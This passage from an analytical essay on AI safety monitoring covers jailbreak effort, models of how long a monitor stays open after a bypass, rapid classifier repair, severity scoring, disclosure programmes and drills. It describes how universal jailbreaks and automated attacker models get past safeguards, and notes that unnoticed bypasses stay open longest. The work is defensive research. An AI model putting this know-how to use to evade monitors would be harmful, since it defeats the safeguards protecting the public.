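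Automation makes hours a less useful measure of effort. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system took 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. A program making 10,000 an hour would match that total in 20 hours, though each attempt would probably be less carefully designed. Such tools are easy to get. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an open-source toolkit, in which one model attacks another, to make hundreds of thousands of attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Developers have them too. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeds more often than human testers, and that training against it made GPT-5.6 substantially harder to manipulate with prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). It therefore makes sense to report the effort needed for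 evasion in money and computing time as well as hours, and to repeat the measurement whenever better attacking tools appear, because there is no obvious way to convert an older figure in human hours into the effort needed with the new tools.

Test results also become outdated without any new technology. Once someone publishes a bypass, everyone else only has to find and copy it, as with the 10-minute break in AISI's comparison, so the effort needed to evade a monitor can fall sharply and suddenly.

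Clymer and colleagues propose to keep testing for as long as the model is in use, either with a permanent team or through a bounty that pays anyone who reports a working bypass. How much this helps depends on who finds the next bypass first. Suppose hired testers put in 500 hours a month and members of the public 20,000, and that testers are ten times as likely to find a bypass in any given hour. The testers will find it first 20% of the time. Doubling the team raises this to 33%. If a bounty instead persuades half of the members of the public who find a bypass first to report it, the developer will hear of the bypass from its first discoverer 60% of the time.

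## Should developers validate the speed of repair as well as the detection rate?

Learning of a bypass early helps only if the developer can then close it. There is a good argument for measuring repair time, which is the time from the first use of a new bypass to the deployment of a working fix. A detection rate goes out of date when attackers change their methods, but repair time depends mostly on the developer's staff, tools and procedures, which change more slowly. A developer who closed each of the last ten bypasses within two days has some reason to expect to close the eleventh as quickly, even without knowing what it will be.

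### A simple model of an open monitor

Suppose attackers take an average of *A* days to find a new bypass and the developer takes *R* days to repair it, after which the attackers start searching again. Each cycle lasts *A* + *R* days, and for *R* of them the monitor is open, meaning that attackers have a bypass that works. Therefore

share of time open = *R*/(*A* + *R*).

| Days to find a bypass (*A*) | Days to repair it (*R*) | Share of time open | Openings per year |
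|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 18 |
| 10 | 3 | 23% | 28 |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 33 |
| 20 | 3 | 13% | 16 |

The share of time the monitor is open to a bypass depends only on the ratio of *R* to *A*, so halving the repair time reduces it as much as doubling the time it takes to find a bypass. The formula also gives a long-run detection rate. If the monitor catches 90% of attacks when closed and 40% when open, and attacks arrive at a steady pace, it catches 78% overall with a three-day repair and 85% with a one-day repair.

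Attacks may speed up once a bypass starts to spread. If the number of successful attacks doubles each day, starting from one, a three-day opening lets through 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 attacks and a one-day opening lets through 1. Over a year, that adds up to about 200 attacks with three-day openings and 33 with one-day openings. In this example, faster repair cuts the harm by a factor of six but the time open by a factor of only 2.5.

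The model underestimates how often the monitor can be bypassed when several bypasses exist at once. If five groups of attackers work independently, each with *A* = 10 and *R* = 3, at least one of them has a working bypass 73% of the time, and cutting the repair time to one day lowers this only to 38%. FAR.AI's testers found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by combining mostly public techniques at random, so an attacker who lost one could have switched to another the same day. In that case *A* is close to zero, and attackers can bypass the monitor nearly all the time, however fast the developer fixes each bypass.

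The quality of the fix matters too. If attackers can get around a narrow fix in two days, *A* falls to 2, and a three-day repair leaves the monitor open 60% of the time. A fix that is too broad wrongly flags harmless users, as happened to some after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier in June 2026. A developer could bring the repair time close to zero by blocking everything, so a repair time means little unless the developer also defines a working fix, including a limit on false positives.

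### Repairing a monitor from a few examples

The idea that fast repair could make up for imperfect defences predates the current models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They asked instead how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their benchmark used six known attack strategies against three language models, each protected by an input classifier.

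All five repair methods in the study used "jailbreak proliferation", in which another language model writes imitations of an observed jailbreak, 1,000 per strategy in the main tests. The best method retrained the classifier on these imitations together with harmless prompts. With one observed example of each strategy, new attacks using the same strategy succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and attacks using an altered version less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the observed examples and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

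Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The researchers had set the classifier's threshold to keep these refusals steady, and they suspect that training on the same kind of harmless prompts used in the test also helped.

The experiment measured how few examples a repair needs, not how long it takes. The researchers also assumed that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards. They chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was probing the repaired classifier for a new weakness. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks around it.

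*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports actual repair times from a later system, which the security company Sangfor uses to update the small classifier that guards its customers' AI systems. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then generates some 4,000 training cases (5 hours), checks and rebalances them (3 hours), and retrains the classifier (6 hours). Two of the six repairs studied in detail needed another 8 hours of training. Repairs therefore took 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

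Between April and June 2026 the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share it can close runs from 68% to nearly 100%. The old process could handle at most three or four threats a month, so it would have left at least seven of the 15 waiting after two months. When threats arrive faster than staff can close them, the queue grows and so does *R*, which the simple model holds constant.

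Ming and colleagues' system deploys a new version automatically only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 0.95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 0.05. On requests for help with gambling, one of the six threats, the repair raised the detection rate from 43% to 99% and cut the false-positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. Those rates come from a test set built around that threat, so they don't measure how often the classifier flags ordinary traffic.

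The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff confirm the threat, so they exclude the time before anyone notices it. If noticing takes five days and fixing takes one, *R* is 6, and with *A* = 10 the monitor is open to attack 38% of the time instead of 9%. Sangfor learns of many threats from customers, its own testers and security forums. Its software also looks for clusters of unfamiliar conversations, but it alerts staff only when a cluster reaches 30 conversations. That threshold is sensible for gambling but too high for a monitor that guards against a rare catastrophe.

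A monitor that fails to detect a new threat may never adapt to it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a rival classifier that flags prompts unlike those it has trained on and then learns from them. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, its detector missed two, which were ordinary-looking requests for new kinds of harmful content, and the classifier never adapted to them. On the other four, it sometimes adapted faster than Sangfor's system, although its final scores were lower.

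### How quickly must a repair arrive?

A repair is fast enough if it arrives before attackers can use the bypass to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues build the second half of their safety case on this comparison. Their hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks that classifiers detect, people publish or bounty hunters submit, and retrains both the assistant and its classifiers on them every 24 hours. The developer's policies are to release the assistant only if its estimated risk is below a threshold, to keep testing the safeguards while the assistant is in use, and to correct any dangerous deployment within one month. If better safeguards don't work in that time, the developer restricts access.

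The researchers say the one-month figure is arbitrary, so they test it with a simulation. In the simulation, would-be attackers with little expertise begin projects at random times. On a chosen day someone releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on the assistant helps as much as it would without safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the risk rises quickly once the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold after three months and eventually levels off. A developer who can always restrict access within a month would therefore act in time.

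The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month limit starts when the developer discovers that risk is rising. The argument therefore works only if the developer makes that discovery within about two months of the jailbreak's appearance. The three-month figure also depends on example parameters and, like the uplift model, on the assumption that a published jailbreak attracts no new attackers.

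Repeated openings also help a patient attacker. Suppose a project needs 30 days of help from the assistant. With *A* = 10 and *R* = 3, an attacker who obtains every new bypass as soon as it appears can get that help in about 130 days. With one-day repairs, it takes about 330 days. Fast repair therefore protects well against long projects if most attackers would give up before then.

None of this protects against harm that takes only hours. If an attacker needs six hours with a working bypass, a one-day repair is too slow, and so is a one-month limit. The number of openings matters more than their length for such threats. In the table, a one-day repair raises that number from 28 to 33 a year, because attackers start their next search sooner. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when one harmful answer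 could do substantial damage. For these threats, the developer has to either make bypasses much harder to find or withhold the dangerous capability.

Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works better if someone uses a new bypass to make a model repeat a swear word before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Such trivial uses may give the developer some warning. Rapid response also works better if most people who find bypasses are well-meaning and use methods similar to the attackers'.

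### Deciding what to repair first

Developers who receive many reports need a way to rank them. Software companies have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses what people who score jailbreaks can learn from that experience. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), in which each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

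The score combines four judgements: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it scores zero overall. Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it, for example, because no repair is possible in the near term or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others that are not yet fixed.

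A jailbreak's severity level can change while the developer is working on a fix. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The level can also rise. A method scores low on availability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, but it gets the full availability score once someone publishes it. Others may have already found the method the researcher is keeping secret, so a developer should be wary of giving such reports a low priority.

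For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This commits it to when work will start, but a useful repair-time claim also needs a deadline for finishing. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating in November 2026, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would make repair times easier to compare. Without one, a company could fix a critical jailbreak slowly and still report a short average repair time by fixing many trivial ones quickly.

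### Getting reports to the people who can act on them

Developers can repair reported jailbreaks quickly only if the reports reach them. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that disclosure to AI developers works badly. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse require researchers to be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had programmes for reporting security flaws, they excluded jailbreaks.

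Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He describes companies that listen but dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. Both men would benefit from better treatment of outside testers, but they base their criticism on published programme rules as well as their own experience.

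Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. AI Frontiers disagrees because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues and from Sangfor support AI Frontiers' argument for the kinds of attack they tested. They don't show that every jailbreak can be fixed quickly, but developers still need to know about any that can't so they can restrict access.

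Confidentiality agreements give a developer time to repair a bypass before attackers learn of it. But the Anthropic programme's rules forbid participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without consent, so outsiders cannot check how long repairs took. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement. They can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company, and can tell other affected developers.

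Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, pass them to every affected company and publish the time to fix for each model. The proposal follows the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Published times would let outsiders compare developers, but they would also give companies a reason to record a late start date or dismiss reports as minor. The clearinghouse would therefore have to record the times and grade the reports itself.

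### Measuring repair time with drills and logs

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response in "drills" before deployment. A drill can also measure how quickly they respond. An outside tester, or a small team within the company, keeps a bypass secret from the monitor's staff and begins using it at a random time. The testers record when someone notices, when staff confirm the problem and when the fix goes live, then test the fix on variants of the bypass and on harmless requests. The drill has to be unannounced, because staff who know it is coming will notice the bypass sooner.

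Holding back a real bypass leaves the monitor open to anyone else who finds it. For dangerous subjects, the team could use a harmless stand-in, such as an invented topic that the developer has trained the monitor to block. To make the test of the repair depend less on luck, Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variants of each jailbreak that testers find and giving one to each team member. That shows whether the daily update blocks the variants as well as the original.

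Drills are expensive, so developers will run few. If staff complete all ten of ten repairs within three days, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of such repairs they would complete in that time is 74%. Raising that limit to 95% would take 59 drills without a failure. The result also applies only to bypasses like those in the drills, and real attackers may find some that are harder to fix.

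Logs of past incidents contain real bypasses, and software security has long records of this kind. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a reported flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. This suggests that many vendors work to the deadline, so the deadline a developer sets for fixing jailbreaks may greatly affect how quickly they are fixed. Attackers are faster, and among flaws that a US government catalogue listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication, the median time to listing was 2 to 5 days in each year since 2022.

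The vendors' median covers only flaws that they eventually fixed. An average over completed repairs has the same weakness, because the slowest repairs are the most likely to be unfinished when someone calculates it. Survival analysis can include unfinished repairs by recording that each has taken at least a certain number of days. Developers may also measure repair time from when a bypass was reported instead of when it was first used. Once they know what the bypass looks like, they can search stored traffic for earlier uses and correct the starting date.

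Bypasses that nobody noticed are harder to account for because they never enter the repair log. Suppose attackers find ten bypasses in a year. The developer notices eight and closes each two days after its first use. The other two stay open for 60 days each, until an unrelated update happens to close them. The average repair time in the log is 2 days, but the true average is 13.6 days. A log of AdaptiveGuard's repairs in the comparison above would likewise include four adaptations but omit the two threats its detector missed. Attackers also benefit when a bypass goes unnoticed, so the error is likely to grow as they adapt.

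Developers can use unannounced drills to correct roughly for bypasses missing from the log. If staff noticed six of ten drill bypasses and the log contains eight real ones, the estimated total is 8/0.6, or about 13, with about five still unnoticed. Real attackers probably hide more carefully than testers do, in which case the true number is higher.
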